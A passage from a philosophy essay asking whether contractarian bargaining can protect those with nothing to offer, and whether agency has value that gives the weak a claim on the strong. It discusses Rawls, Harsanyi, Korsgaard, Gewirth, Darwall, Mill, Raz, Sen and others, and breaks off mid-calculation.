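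Self-interested bargainers also have a reason to protect some people who have nothing to offer, as a form of insurance. A healthy adult could have an accident tomorrow, so he has a selfish reason to join a scheme that supports people who become disabled. He has no such reason to support people disabled from birth, because he can't become one of them.

Vanderschraaf claimed only that rational, self-interested people *can* agree to share with everyone. That answers one of the three objections Van Schoelandt distinguishes, that a theory of mutual advantage could never protect the vulnerable. Another is that such a theory doesn't guarantee their protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this, and thinks defenders of such theories must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. He leaves the question of whether protection is likely to further research. Eriksson's argument gives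 some reason to doubt that it is, at least where the able can identify the permanently vulnerable and act together.

Those who can contribute may not be able to act together, however, and Sugden's version of the game shows why that helps the vulnerable. He models a practice once common in some British working-class communities. In each period one randomly chosen worker falls sick, and the others decide whether to contribute to a collection for him. A worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing, and with it his claim to help, until he contributes again. If the group also includes a few people who can never contribute but always count as being in good standing, each worker still does better to keep the rule than to break it alone. So self-interest can sustain help for the vulnerable once everyone expects it.

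Sugden nonetheless denies that the arrangement is mutually advantageous. He imagines such practices growing out of agreements between pairs of people, like Hume's two farmers. An able person would have no reason to make such an agreement with someone who could never help him. Sugden thinks the rule could have come to cover the vulnerable in other ways. People might have stretched "everyone who is not sick should contribute" into "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Or they might have thought it inhumane to exclude neighbours who, through no fault of their own, could not meet the conditions. On the second account, the concern for the weak that the bargain preserves did not come from bargaining.

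Eriksson makes a similar objection to Vanderschraaf, who complains that Gauthier assumes part of the morality he wants to derive by building property rights into the starting point of his bargain. Vanderschraaf's decision to require contributions only from those who can make them is also a moral one, and self-interested contributors would have no reason to make it. It is also hard to know where inclusion should stop. Vanderschraaf concluded that without the Contribution Requirement the theory may include too many beings, including embryos and some animals. If the able agreed to punish anyone who failed to feed stray dogs, feeding them would be in everyone's interest too. The game can reward people for including whoever is on the list of innocents, but it doesn't determine who should be on it.

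### Choosing before anyone knows who is strong

People might also protect the weak by committing themselves to restraint before they know how much power they will have, much as healthy adults buy insurance before they know whether they will fall ill.

Suppose that restraint costs a strong party 1 and is worth 5 to a weak one. A party that already knows it is strong would simply lose 1. A party that has an 80 per cent chance of being strong, and can bind everyone to restraint in advance, expects

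0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5 = 0.2,

so it gains by committing. At 90 per cent it expects

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4,

and should refuse. The break-even point is a chance of five in six. In general, if restraint costs c and is worth b, the commitment pays when the chance of being strong is below b/(b + c).

A commitment by the strong to spare the weak works best where it's hard to predict who will be strong. Two rival towns that can't tell which will prosper have good reason to promise that the winner will spare the loser. A group that has ruled for generations and expects to go on ruling has no such reason. The people who most need protection are therefore often the least likely to get it this way, because everybody could foresee their weakness.

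John Harsanyi and John Rawls avoid the problem by changing the odds. In papers of 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi proposed that a person makes a moral judgement when he chooses as if he had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In an encounter between one strong party and one weak one, this gives each role a probability of one half, and restraint is worth

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2.

The chooser may in fact be certain to be the strong one, but Harsanyi's procedure tells him to ignore that.

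Rawls's parties, who choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", try to improve the worst position they might end up in, without considering probabilities. The difference matters when the weak are a small minority. If nine people in ten are strong, and restraint lowers each strong person's welfare by 1 and raises each weak person's by 5, average welfare falls by 0.4. Harsanyi's chooser would therefore reject restraint, while Rawls's parties would accept it, provided the strong still end up better off than the weak.

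Both of them used this ignorance as a device for working out what impartiality requires, not as a description of real people. Rawls hid people's talents from them because he thought nobody deserves to have been born talented. The device has force for people who want to be impartial, but a strong party that doesn't want to be can reply that it knows who it is. The device therefore protects the weak by relying on the moral commitment that the bargaining argument was supposed to do without.

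Rawls's own version doesn't even protect all of them. Sugden notes that Rawls set aside people whose permanent disabilities prevent them from cooperating in the usual way. His parties don't know how able they are, but they know they are able enough to take part. Van Schoelandt mentions one attempt to fix this, Cynthia Stark's proposal to bring in severely disabled people at a later stage, when the parties choose a constitution.

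### Restraint after the fact

Even a party that would gain by committing in advance has a reason to break its word once it finds that it is strong. Courts or a ruler may be able to stop it, but the strong often control the courts.

Gary Drescher, in *Good and Real* (2006), and Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), make related arguments that restraint can be rational for an agent that already knows it is strong. Both begin with cases in which one agent's choice is linked to another's without causing it. Suppose that two exact copies of a person play a single prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, where neither can influence the other. Because they think alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice it does, and so can expect to do better by cooperating than by cheating.

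Drescher thinks that links of this kind support something close to the Golden Rule. If a person exploits someone weaker because it pays, she should expect stronger people who reason as she does to exploit her. Oesterheld applies the idea on a much larger scale. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who reason as we do but have different goals. If we give some weight to their goals, we get evidence that they give weight to ours, even though we will never meet. The agent we help need not be the one that helps us, since A can help B, who helps C, who helps A.

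This gives a strong agent a reason for restraint, but only if it is sometimes weak. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit each time it shows restraint as the stronger party, and gains 5 each time a stronger party shows restraint toward it. If it is stronger in 80 encounters out of 100, it gives up 80 units and can gain at most 100 in the other 20. It comes out ahead only if its own decision to show restraint raises the probability that stronger parties will do the same by more than 80 percentage points, which requires them to be very similar to it. If it is stronger in 90 encounters, it gives up 90 units and can gain at most 50, so it would lose even if its decision raised that probability from 0 to 100 percent. The calculation is the same as before, except that the possible gain is now multiplied by the increase in probability.

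An agent that will never meet anyone stronger gets nothing back on this calculation, but a more radical idea of Drescher's might still apply to it. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about prediction and choice, in which the boxes are transparent. One box holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million only if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the player, on seeing the money there, would take that box alone. If the player sees that both boxes are full, she could take both and be $1,000 richer, but Drescher argues that she should leave the $1,000, because people who would take it don't find the million.

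By analogy, a strong agent might keep to the policy that would have been best for it before it knew that it was strong. But whether the player gets the million depends on what she is disposed to do, while an agent's strength usually doesn't depend on whether it is disposed to be merciful. How the agent would have fared if it had been weak and someone like it had been strong may depend on its disposition, but it now knows that this didn't happen. So the question is whether anyone has a reason to make a real sacrifice for a benefit in a situation that they know is not their own.

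Defenders point out that agents with such a policy do better on average across all the positions they might have occupied. Critics reply that the average is irrelevant to someone who already knows which position she occupies. Many critics also reject an earlier step in the argument. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a kind of Newcomb problem, and that the rational choice is still to cheat, because cooperating does not make the other player cooperate.

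Even if the defenders are right, the agent still has to decide how much of what it knows to disregard. If it imagines itself at a moment when it had a 90 per cent chance of becoming strong, the commitment would have left it 0.4 worse off on average, and the agent has no reason to honour it now. If it goes back further, to a point before it knew which country or century it would be born in, its chance of being strong may drop to one half, and the commitment looks excellent. Rawls and Harsanyi go back as far as they do because they want a standpoint that favours nobody. Someone who wants restraint to follow from rationality alone needs a different reason, and no obvious fact about rationality picks out the right moment.

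### Beings that no bargainer could have been

Hume's creatures could, at least in principle, benefit more from this reasoning than from the ordinary bargaining argument. They are rational, and a human and a creature could each imagine having been the other. If the two think enough alike, human restraint is linked to what the creatures would have done with human power.

Animals are in a worse position. *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of Peter Carruthers's book *The Animals Issue* (1992), assumes for simplicity that no animal is a rational agent. Rawls's parties don't know how intelligent they are, but they do know that they are rational agents, so a rule that protected only rational agents would be certain to protect them. The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals* extend the argument to T. M. Scanlon's theory, on which moral rules are those that no one seeking free agreement could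 reasonably reject. If the people seeking agreement can't rely on any earlier belief that animals matter, they won't agree to give animals basic rights.

We could thicken the veil by telling the parties that they might turn out to be dogs, but whoever designed the veil would include that possibility only if they already thought that what happens to dogs matters. Suppose restraint towards dogs makes humans worse off by 1 and dogs better off by 5. By the earlier arithmetic, a party that thinks it has more than a one in six chance of being a dog should vote for restraint. No bargainer has ever been at risk of becoming a dog, so that probability comes from the veil's designer.

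Babies and people with brain injuries are easier to include. Every bargainer was once a baby, and any of them might have suffered brain damage at birth, so a veil of ignorance can hide these facts without requiring anyone to imagine being a different creature. People whose genetic disability has shaped their minds from the start are a harder case, because it isn't clear that anyone else could have been born as one of them. It would be strange, though, if what others owed them depended on that metaphysical question.

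The arguments from correlated choice are hard to extend to dogs for another reason. A dog doesn't reason about how to treat the weak, so a human who spares a dog learns nothing about what dogs would do to humans. Oesterheld accepts this consequence, since on his account an agent benefits in this way only by helping those who cooperate on the same grounds.

A supporter might argue that there may be beings who stand to humans as humans stand to dogs, and that a human who spares dogs gets some evidence that such beings spare humans. But humans would get the same protection from a narrower policy of sparing only those weaker beings who can reason about policies. That policy is less restrictive, because it lets humans do as they like with dogs. The able people in Vanderschraaf's game could likewise keep all the benefits of sharing while leaving out the people who would never provide, and correlation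 between agents doesn't remove that option.

The narrow policy is risky, however, if nobody knows where a stronger being would draw the line. Humans draw it just below themselves, and a being that surpassed humans as far as humans surpass dogs might do the same, regarding human reasoning as too crude to count. Someone who takes this possibility seriously has a selfish reason to support a more generous line, but that reason is only as strong as the chance that such beings exist and choose in a similar way.

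Andrew Critch tries to work out where agents would draw such lines using his notion of "Schelling goodness". The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate can often coordinate anyway, for instance by going to the same landmark to meet, because one option stands out to all of them. Critch tries to predict which moral verdicts a very wide range of intelligent beings would converge on if each tried to give the answer that the others would give. A norm against intruding on other agents' boundaries is a plausible candidate, since nearly any agent has something it wants to protect and can guess that others do too.

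It is less clear how far down the scale of power such a norm would reach. Agents of roughly similar power, who can notice what others do and change their own behaviour in response, clearly benefit from it. A vastly stronger being has much less use for a norm that protects beings far below it. One argument for extending the norm is that every agent except the strongest wants protection from those above it, and any cut-off by power looks arbitrary to those just below it. But a cut-off at the ability to respond to norms isn't arbitrary, so the bargaining argument doesn't extend to living things that lack this ability, such as locusts and grass.

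The norm might instead apply by degrees, giving grass a tiny amount of consideration and a chimpanzee much more. That avoids a sharp cut-off, but enough grass could then outweigh a person, unless each additional field counts for less than the one before. The weights also need a justification. If they depend on how useful it is to be on good terms with a being, grass should get nothing, since it will never return a favour or remember an injury. Weights based on how much of an agent each being is would no longer depend on what anyone can gain from that being.

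## Can the value of agency be derived from being an agent?

Weighting beings by their degree of agency makes sense only if agency matters for its own sake, and the masters of Hume's defenceless creatures may deny that it does. Some philosophers think the masters can't consistently deny this, because anyone who acts must value agency, in others as well as in themselves. If these philosophers are right, agents with nothing to bargain with still have a claim on the strong, because the argument doesn't depend on what anyone can offer or threaten.

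### Korsgaard's regress

Kant held that people must never treat humanity merely as a means, whether in themselves or in others, but always also as an end. Korsgaard reconstructed his argument for this in 1986, and Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates and revises her version. By "humanity" she means the capacity to determine one's ends through rational choice, which belongs to the highest grade of agency. The argument works back from something a person wants to whatever makes it worth wanting:

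1. A rational agent can't decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good.
2. Most of her ends are just things she happens to want, and nothing about those things on their own makes them good.
3. So she must suppose that her own rational choice makes them good.
4. In supposing this, she treats her capacity for rational choice as something of fundamental value.
5. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value it in them too.

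A woman who gives up her evenings to build a boat must think it worth having, but the world has no particular need of another boat. Korsgaard thinks the boat is worth having because the woman chose it. If her choice can make the boat worth having, then she must matter as a chooser, and so must her neighbour, who makes choices as she does.

Langton doubts every step in this argument. A person could think her actions rational without thinking her ends good, or think her ends good without supposing that she made them so. She could claim the power to make things good and deny it to others, or grant others the power and still deny that they have value in themselves. Finally, even if she had to believe that they have value, that belief might be false. This last objection is a problem for any argument that infers the value of agents from what agents must believe.

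Wanting the boat doesn't show that choosing it makes it good, because sailing may be worthwhile whether or not anyone chooses it. Langton compares two uses of the word "Out!". An umpire who says it is trying to report what has already happened, while a boss who says it to an employee makes it true by saying it. Korsgaard thinks that choosing an end is like what the boss does. If it is more like what the umpire does, the pleasures of sailing can explain why the boat is worth building, without any appeal to the value of the boat-builder.

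Langton also asks why the source of a good thing must itself be good. War can produce good poets, and chicken manure can produce good roses. She writes that we have no more reason to expect the creators of goodness to be good than to expect the creators of babies to be babies. The Kant scholar Allen Wood has warned against this kind of comparison, because manure explains why the roses exist, not why they are good. He prefers a comparison with authority: someone who treats a doctor's recommendations as authoritative must already respect the doctor's authority. But the doctor has authority because she knows facts about health that don't depend on her say-so. Langton points out that Wood can accept that facts about value are similarly independent of anyone's say-so, but Korsgaard can't easily do so.

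Donald Regan reports that he cannot find in himself the kind of worth that the argument is meant to establish. He says he isn't depressed or short of self-esteem. He thinks that much of what goes on in his life has intrinsic value, and that this matters to how others should treat him. But he finds no further worth of his own that explains why any of it is important.

Korsgaard no longer claims that the source of all value must itself be valuable. She now argues that valuing a person normally consists in treating that person's choices and interests as important. A boat-builder who treats the boat as worth her time just because it is important to her is therefore valuing herself. This answers the objection about manure, since nobody values manure by caring about its interests. But the argument works only if she has no further reason for wanting the boat. If she is building it because she thinks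 sailing is a fine thing for anyone to do, her work shows that she values sailing, but it may show nothing about how she values herself.

According to Kerstein (2001), Korsgaard claims that people who don't take humanity to be valuable have no reason to do anything at all. But only people who already agree that nothing is good independently of choice have to accept this conclusion. In *Value without regress*, Jens Timmermann (2006) denies that Kant himself reasoned this way, and thinks Kant was wise not to base people's special status on their conferring value on what they choose.

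Korsgaard has also come to think that people confer value even on themselves. Langton considers what this implies for someone who stops doing so, using the case of Maria von Herbert, a careful reader of Kant who wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair had ended. In a later letter she told him that nothing attracted her and that she felt superfluous. If people have value only because they value themselves, Langton argues, then Maria had none, and her despair was an accurate judgement. Kant's own view was that her worth didn't depend on anyone's attitude, including hers. Korsgaard could reply that other people, who do value their own humanity, have to value Maria's as well. That would secure Maria's worth, but it would make it depend on other people's consistency.

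Even if the argument succeeds, it seems to cover only beings capable of rational choice, which leaves out a stray cat. But Korsgaard holds that people must value all sentient beings as ends in themselves, and *Korsgaard´s Expanded Regress Argument* (2023) examines how she extends the regress to animals. In her current version, people express the value they place on themselves when they treat what is good for them as good absolutely. Things can be good or bad for a cat too, so the cat now has a claim. This extension bases a being's claim mainly on the fact that things can go well or badly for it, and less on its ability to set its own goals.

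### Gewirth's argument from what agents need

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to reach a similar conclusion without claiming that choice makes things good. He began with what every agent needs, and each step is something the agent must accept from its own point of view:

1. I act for some purpose that I regard as good enough to act for.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them.
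3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them, since otherwise I would accept that others may take away what I must have.
5. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent has the same reason, so I must grant every agent the same right.

Gewirth used "well-being" to mean conditions of successful action, such as life and health. If the argument works, it protects Hume's creatures, because they have purposes and need freedom to pursue them. Their masters would contradict themselves if they claimed rights as agents but denied those rights to the creatures.

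Critics have focused on the step from needing something to having a right to it. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that a person may need something without claiming a right to it. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent can want others not to interfere without supposing that any rule requires them not to.

Suppose two travellers in a desert find a canteen with enough water for one. Each must have the water to survive. Each will try to get it, and neither has to think the other is wrong to try. Gewirth would say that if one traveller denies that the other has a duty to leave the water alone, he accepts that the other may take it, which is inconsistent with "I must have it". But "may take it" can mean either that no rule forbids the other to take the water or that the traveller consents to losing it. He accepts only the first,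 so he can fight for the water without contradicting himself.

Gewirth replied that the right an agent claims at this point is only prudential, meaning the agent claims it for the sake of its own purposes. It becomes a moral right, he argued, once the agent extends it to everyone. But extending a prudential claim to everyone produces only more prudential claims. Each traveller must admit that the other has just as good a reason to want the water, but it doesn't follow that either has a reason to leave it for the other.

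Hobbes had already described a world of such claims in *Leviathan*. He wrote that in the state of nature everyone has a right to everything, even to one another's bodies. This right is a liberty, so it puts nobody else under a duty. People in the state of nature recognise that everyone needs safety and has the same liberty to pursue it, but they still end up at war because nobody has agreed to stop. An agent could therefore accept everything Gewirth says about its needs, apply it consistently to everyone, and still be in the state of war from which the bargaining argument starts.

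Korsgaard's argument has the same weakness at its last step. If I must value my own capacity for choice, consistency requires me to admit that you must value yours, but it is less clear that I must value yours too. In her early work, Korsgaard answered that someone who gives his own ends special weight treats them as important because they are *his*, when the argument had traced their importance to his humanity. An egoist can reply that the argument traced their importance to his own humanity, which nobody else has.

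In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard added that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. A person who hears another's reason can't treat it as mere noise, just as she can't hear her own language that way. That seems right about understanding a reason, but she can understand a reason and still oppose it. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to castle, and that gives her a reason to stop him.

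### Why be an agent at all?

David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He argued against constitutivism, the attempt to derive the norms of rationality and morality from what is essential to being an agent. Nobody can play chess without following its rules, but this matters only to people who have a reason to play. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that a given theory treats as essential to agency. If a philosopher tells him that nobody can act without valuing agency, the shmagent can answer that he is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. To persuade him, the philosopher would have to show him a reason to be an agent, and that reason could not come from the nature of agency.

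Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency has a wider scope. Someone who gives up chess still acts in other ways, whereas every game, job and institution is itself a form of acting. Second, people can't step outside agency to judge it. A chess player can stop playing and consider whether the game is worth her time, but anyone who considers whether agency is worthwhile is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Ferrero credits the clearest statements of this second point to David Velleman.

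On this reply, the shmagent's objection is self-defeating, because by demanding a reason he takes part in the practice he says he doesn't care about. If he doesn't demand a reason, he isn't raising an objection, and philosophers need not answer him. Ferrero accepts that agency can end. People fall asleep, lose consciousness and die, and an agent may even decide to give up her agency. But while she is deciding, she is still trying to find out what she has good reason to do.

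Enoch replies that a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess can't leave the game but may still have no reason to try to win. Being stuck with an activity doesn't by itself give its aims any authority. Matthew Silverstein goes further than Ferrero in admitting that agents can escape agency, but he argues that nobody outside it could ask what they ought to do. He adds that the norms of agency can have authority over agents even if agency can't justify itself.

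Ferrero's reply is convincing against a shmagent who joins the discussion, but it doesn't establish that agency is valuable. He relies only on a thin notion of agency, the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons and to ask for and give reasons. He leaves open whether any substantive moral principles follow from it, and he warns that agents who reflect on their agency may not end up endorsing it. Someone might be unable to stop deliberating and wish that she could. The reply also concerns each person's relation to their own agency. A tyrant who can't step outside his own agency still exercises it when he weighs reasons for imprisoning people, and the reply doesn't show that he must value theirs.

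*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan 2025) describes a related objection from the Kant scholar Paul Guyer. If Korsgaard says that people should do something because being an agent requires it, they can ask why they should care about being agents. Guyer thinks she will eventually have to take the value of agency or rationality as basic, and he reads Kant as treating the value of freedom as basic too. A philosopher who follows Guyer may be right that agency matters for its own sake, but has given up trying to prove it to those who disagree.

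### A universe with only Chris and Dorothy

In Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, the argument begins with an outside observer and not with the commitments of an agent. Tomasik imagines three universes and asks what matters in each. His reasoning has five steps:

1. In a universe of stars and empty planets, where nobody cares about anything, nothing matters.
2. Now add one being, Chris, whose only concern is what he sees as his ethical obligation to build domino towers. There is then some sense in which it is ethical for Chris to build them.
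3. Add Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers. Ethics began to apply only when the two of them came into existence, so both of their concerns count.
4. If Dorothy's concern is twice as strong as Chris's, it counts twice as much, and it is best that there are no towers.
5. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of beings with concerns of finite strength.

The result is preference utilitarianism, the view that people should satisfy preferences as far as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones. This view conflicts sharply with the bargaining argument. Suppose Chris can build his towers no matter what Dorothy does, and she has nothing to offer him, so he has no self-interested reason to hold back. By Tomasik's reasoning he should still hold back, because his preference has a strength of 1 and hers a strength of 2. If there were three people like Chris, their preferences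 would add up to 3 and they should build the towers, even if Dorothy were strong enough to knock them all down.

The argument also covers more beings than Korsgaard's original version. Tomasik includes a mouse that has no idea of itself as a creature with wishes, because its pain still matters to it. He would even give a thermostat an extremely small moral weight, though he leaves open whether to require a minimum level of thought and feeling.

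The argument moves quickly from the empty universe to Chris's. It is plausible that nothing can matter unless somebody cares about something, but it doesn't follow that whatever somebody cares about matters, except to that person. If a universe's only inhabitant believed that the stars were cold, his would be the only opinion about them, and it would still be false. Tomasik calls Chris's building ethical only in a "quasi-universal" sense, perhaps because he sees this difficulty. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts beyond what beings care about will find the step easier to accept.

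Dorothy's arrival creates a further difficulty. Her preference gives her a reason to knock down towers and Chris's gives him a reason to build them, but neither preference is for the best overall result. Only an observer who already wants to be impartial between them would add the two together. Harsanyi's procedure has the same impartiality built in. Elsewhere in the essay, Tomasik supports impartiality with the Golden Rule, arguing that because he would want others to satisfy his preferences, the nicest way to treat them is to satisfy theirs. A kind reader will agree, but Chris cares only about dominoes, so he has no reason to be nice.

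It is also unclear how anyone could know that Dorothy cares twice as much. Economists can represent a consistent person's preferences with numbers, but those numbers have no natural unit. If towers are worth 1 to Chris and their absence 0, then 10 and 0 represent his preferences equally well, because they predict the same choices. Dorothy's 2 outweighs his 1 but not his 10. Tomasik accepts that comparisons between people require value judgements. As a partial guide, he suggests looking inside the brain. He compares a decision to an election in which a preference is strong if many neurons vote and most of them vote the same way.

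Tomasik applies the same idea to a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured, even though it gets no enjoyment from it. Respecting the pig's agency would seem to mean satisfying that desire. Tomasik gives more weight to the parts of the pig's brain that register the suffering, and he calls the resulting view a blend of preference utilitarianism and the view that only happiness and suffering count. Most people would probably agree with him about the pig. If so, they don't think that wanting something is always enough to make it matter, even when the being that wants it is the only one affected.

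### Does a bargain presuppose respect?

Stephen Darwall tried to find the standing of agents in something that bargainers already do. His book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) concerns claims that one person addresses to another. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him care about your pain, in which case his reason is that the pain is bad, and a passer-by who could stop it would have the same reason. Or you might demand that he move, which assumes that you have the authority to make demands about your own foot and that he is answerable to you. Darwall argues that agreements involve authority of this kind. His argument can be put like this:

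1. In a binding agreement, each party gives the other the authority to demand that she keep her word.
2. A party can do this only if she already has the standing to accept or refuse terms and to hold others to them.
3. The agreement can't be what gives her this standing, because she needed it in order to agree.
4. So anyone who makes a binding agreement treats the other party as having a standing that their agreement didn't create.
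5. People have this standing because they can make claims and answer for what they do, so everyone with that capacity has it.

If Darwall is right, agents can't matter only because they can make deals, since making a deal already involves treating the other party as someone who can make claims. The standing he describes is an authority that others should respect, but it gives nobody a reason to create more agents.

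The United States kept acquiring land from the Great Lakes peoples by treaty after it no longer needed them as allies, and Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations only in 1871. On Darwall's account, a government that signs a treaty to buy land treats the other side as having the authority to sell or refuse. The Americans would therefore have kept acknowledging an authority that had not declined along with Native power, even while they exploited their greater power. A Hobbesian would say that the United States used treaties because they were cheaper than wars.

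A Hobbesian can answer Darwall that expected retaliation is enough to make agreements binding. Hobbes's "fool" thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that such a man can't expect to be accepted into any group he needs for protection, unless its members make a mistake about him. Likewise, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can cooperate without either thinking that the other has any authority. On this account, calling an agreement binding just means that breaking it can be expected to leave the breaker worse off.

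In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod describes how enemy soldiers in the trenches of the Western Front often avoided killing one another for long periods, even though their commanders wanted them to fight. Each side faced the same enemy unit for weeks and could punish it for an attack, so this restraint could begin without anyone recognising anyone else's right not to be shot. But Axelrod also tells of a German soldier who, after a sudden burst of shelling, climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology to the British, blaming the Prussian artillery. He may have been trying to prevent retaliation, but Axelrod thought he also felt moral regret for a breach of trust. If so, the two sides had come to see themselves as answerable to each other.

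Hobbesians can explain why complaints and apologies would be useful even if nobody had any real authority. A complaint warns others about a cheat, and an apology suggests that the cheating won't happen again. So people may talk as if they had authority over one another when all they have is the power to withdraw cooperation. Darwall would reply that this leaves out the difference between obligation and pressure. If agreements were binding only because breaking them had bad consequences for whoever broke them, breaking a promise would be no different from refusing to pay a gangster.

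The reply is persuasive about what people ordinarily mean by an agreement, but someone who cares only about results can stop making agreements in that sense and make predictions instead. He can exchange goods, watch for retaliation and keep his word when it benefits him, without accepting that anyone has a right to demand anything of him. Darwall's argument also doesn't force a conqueror to recognise people he never bargains with. And recognising the other party to an agreement may not commit someone to recognising everyone with the same capacity. Two companies that sign a contract treat each other as having standing to make claims, but they get that standing from the law.

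Hume's two farmers illustrate the difference between an agreement and a prediction. Suppose the first farmer has helped with his neighbour's harvest, and the neighbour then learns that the first farmer is about to move far away and will never be able to retaliate or tell anyone. The threat of retaliation no longer gives the neighbour a reason to help in return. Darwall can say that the neighbour still owes the help if, when they made their deal, he accepted the first farmer's right to claim it. If the neighbour only predicted that cooperating would be in his interest, he accepted no such right, and the prediction is no longer true.

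## Is agency a good that there should be more of?

Korsgaard, Gewirth and Darwall all asked what people owe to existing agents. Such obligations don't settle whether there should be more agents. The neighbour owes that particular departing farmer a day's work whether or not the world would be better with more farmers in it. Other philosophers have treated agency as part of a good life, which a person can have more or less of, like health or knowledge. If they are right, there may be reason to promote agency as well as not to interfere with it.

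### Choosing one's own life

John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for agency as a good in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), whose title calls individuality an element of well-being. Mill wrote that someone who lets custom choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, judge and then hold to his decision. These abilities grow only with use. Mill granted that a person might follow a good path without them, but he asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He also imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn and fight battles, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his own day for them.

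Mill was a utilitarian, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative dimensions of autonomy* cites him to show that autonomy has a place in utilitarian theories too. Most of his reasons concern results. People differ, so a way of life that suits one person will cramp another, and timid people can learn from bold ones who try new ways of living. Mill's example of machines replacing people is harder to explain by results, because the houses they built and the corn they grew would be just as good. But the machines presumably feel nothing, so a reader who shares Mill's sense that the exchange would be a loss may be regretting the loss of the people's happiness, not their judgement.

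Mill did not extend this liberty to children or to societies he considered backward. He thought despotism was legitimate in such societies if it aimed to improve them. He had spent most of his working life at the East India Company. Someone who values agency as something to develop can take that as a reason to override the choices people make now.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described autonomy as an ideal of self-creation, in which a person is part author of her own life. Colburn, who writes on whether the state should promote autonomy, adopts a similar conception. Raz held that autonomy requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He illustrated the last condition with two examples. A man trapped in a pit has enough food and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether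 to scratch his ear. A woman on an island spends every waking moment escaping a fierce animal that hunts her. Both make choices, but neither has much say in what kind of life to lead, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all about survival.

Raz thought autonomy was valuable only in the pursuit of worthwhile ends. On his view, a man who freely chooses a career of cruelty is no better off for having chosen it, and nobody has reason to keep cruel careers open just to give people more choice. Raz also tied the value of autonomy to societies where people choose their own work and spouses, because it is hard to live well in them without autonomy. He did not claim that everyone who lived under other customs had a worse life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports a similar doubt that autonomy, as philosophers specify its conditions,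 may not be an unqualified value for everyone.

If one option is best for a woman, it is not clear why it should matter that she chooses it rather than simply receiving it. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* discusses cases in which this puzzle does not arise, because no option is best. A nurse's life and a cellist's life may both be good, though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Robert Nozick called this situation "creative pluralism". Even an adviser who knew everything about the two lives would have no correct answer to give, so the choice expresses something about the person who makes it.

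### Hurka and Sen

Thomas Hurka's "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) compares two people who do the same good thing, one having chosen it from ten options and the other having had no alternative. Hurka argues that the first has done more, because she has made it true both that she does this thing and that she does not do the other nine. The second person cannot take credit for avoiding things he was never able to do. Hurka concludes that if autonomy is good in itself, it is good because it realises agency, which he understands as making a difference to the world.

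This explains why options that a person would never take might still matter to her. If a woman could leave her village but stays, staying is her own doing, which it would not be if the road were closed. But worthless options also give people something to reject. A shop that stocks nine more brands of identical salt does little for its customers' agency. Hurka could count only options that differ in important ways, but he would then need a view about which differences are important, and his explanation would depend partly on that view.

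Gustafsson (2019) makes a more formal objection in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. He argues that if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, its value must meet five conditions. One is that a set of options offers some valuable freedom if rational people could differ about which option is best. Another is that this value does not increase when we add an option that every rational person would rank below those already available. Each condition is attractive, but Gustafsson gives a case in which the five cannot all hold. He concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value, though someone who disagrees could reject one of the conditions instead.

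Amartya Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, treat well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. A woman who goes to prison for her country's independence may achieve what she most wanted and be much worse off for it. An observer has to consider both her goals and how well her life goes to see that she succeeded and that she is worse off.

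Sen also distinguished control over an outcome from what he called effective power. An unconscious patient has effective power if other people reliably do what he would choose, and do it because he would choose it. In the earlier example, the neighbour who finishes the boat-builder's boat unasked leaves her with neither control nor effective power, because she would have chosen to build it herself.

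On Sen's view, then, giving people more agency need not make them better off, and will sometimes make them worse off. Giri, of the Madras Institute of Development Studies, objects that the division between agency and well-being is unhelpful, and that Sen neglects how people develop themselves. Mill would have had some sympathy with this, since he thought that exercising judgement was part of living well. But even if agency and well-being usually increase together, the prisoner's case is hard to describe without something like Sen's division.

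### A means to nobody knows what

Philosophers who deny that freedom is an end usually say that it is valuable for what people do with it. Ian Carter's *The independent value of freedom* (1995) argues for a position in between. As Garnett explains the terms, a liberty's specific value is its value as a liberty to do a particular thing, such as crossing the street, and its non-specific value is its value simply as liberty. Carter argues that freedom can have non-specific value and still be a means. Similarly, a traveller who takes cash to a country she has never visited values it only for what it will buy, but she can't yet say what that is.

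A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose each option open to a person has a one in ten chance of turning out to be worthwhile for her, independently of the others, and that one worthwhile option is all she needs. With n options, the probability that she will have one is

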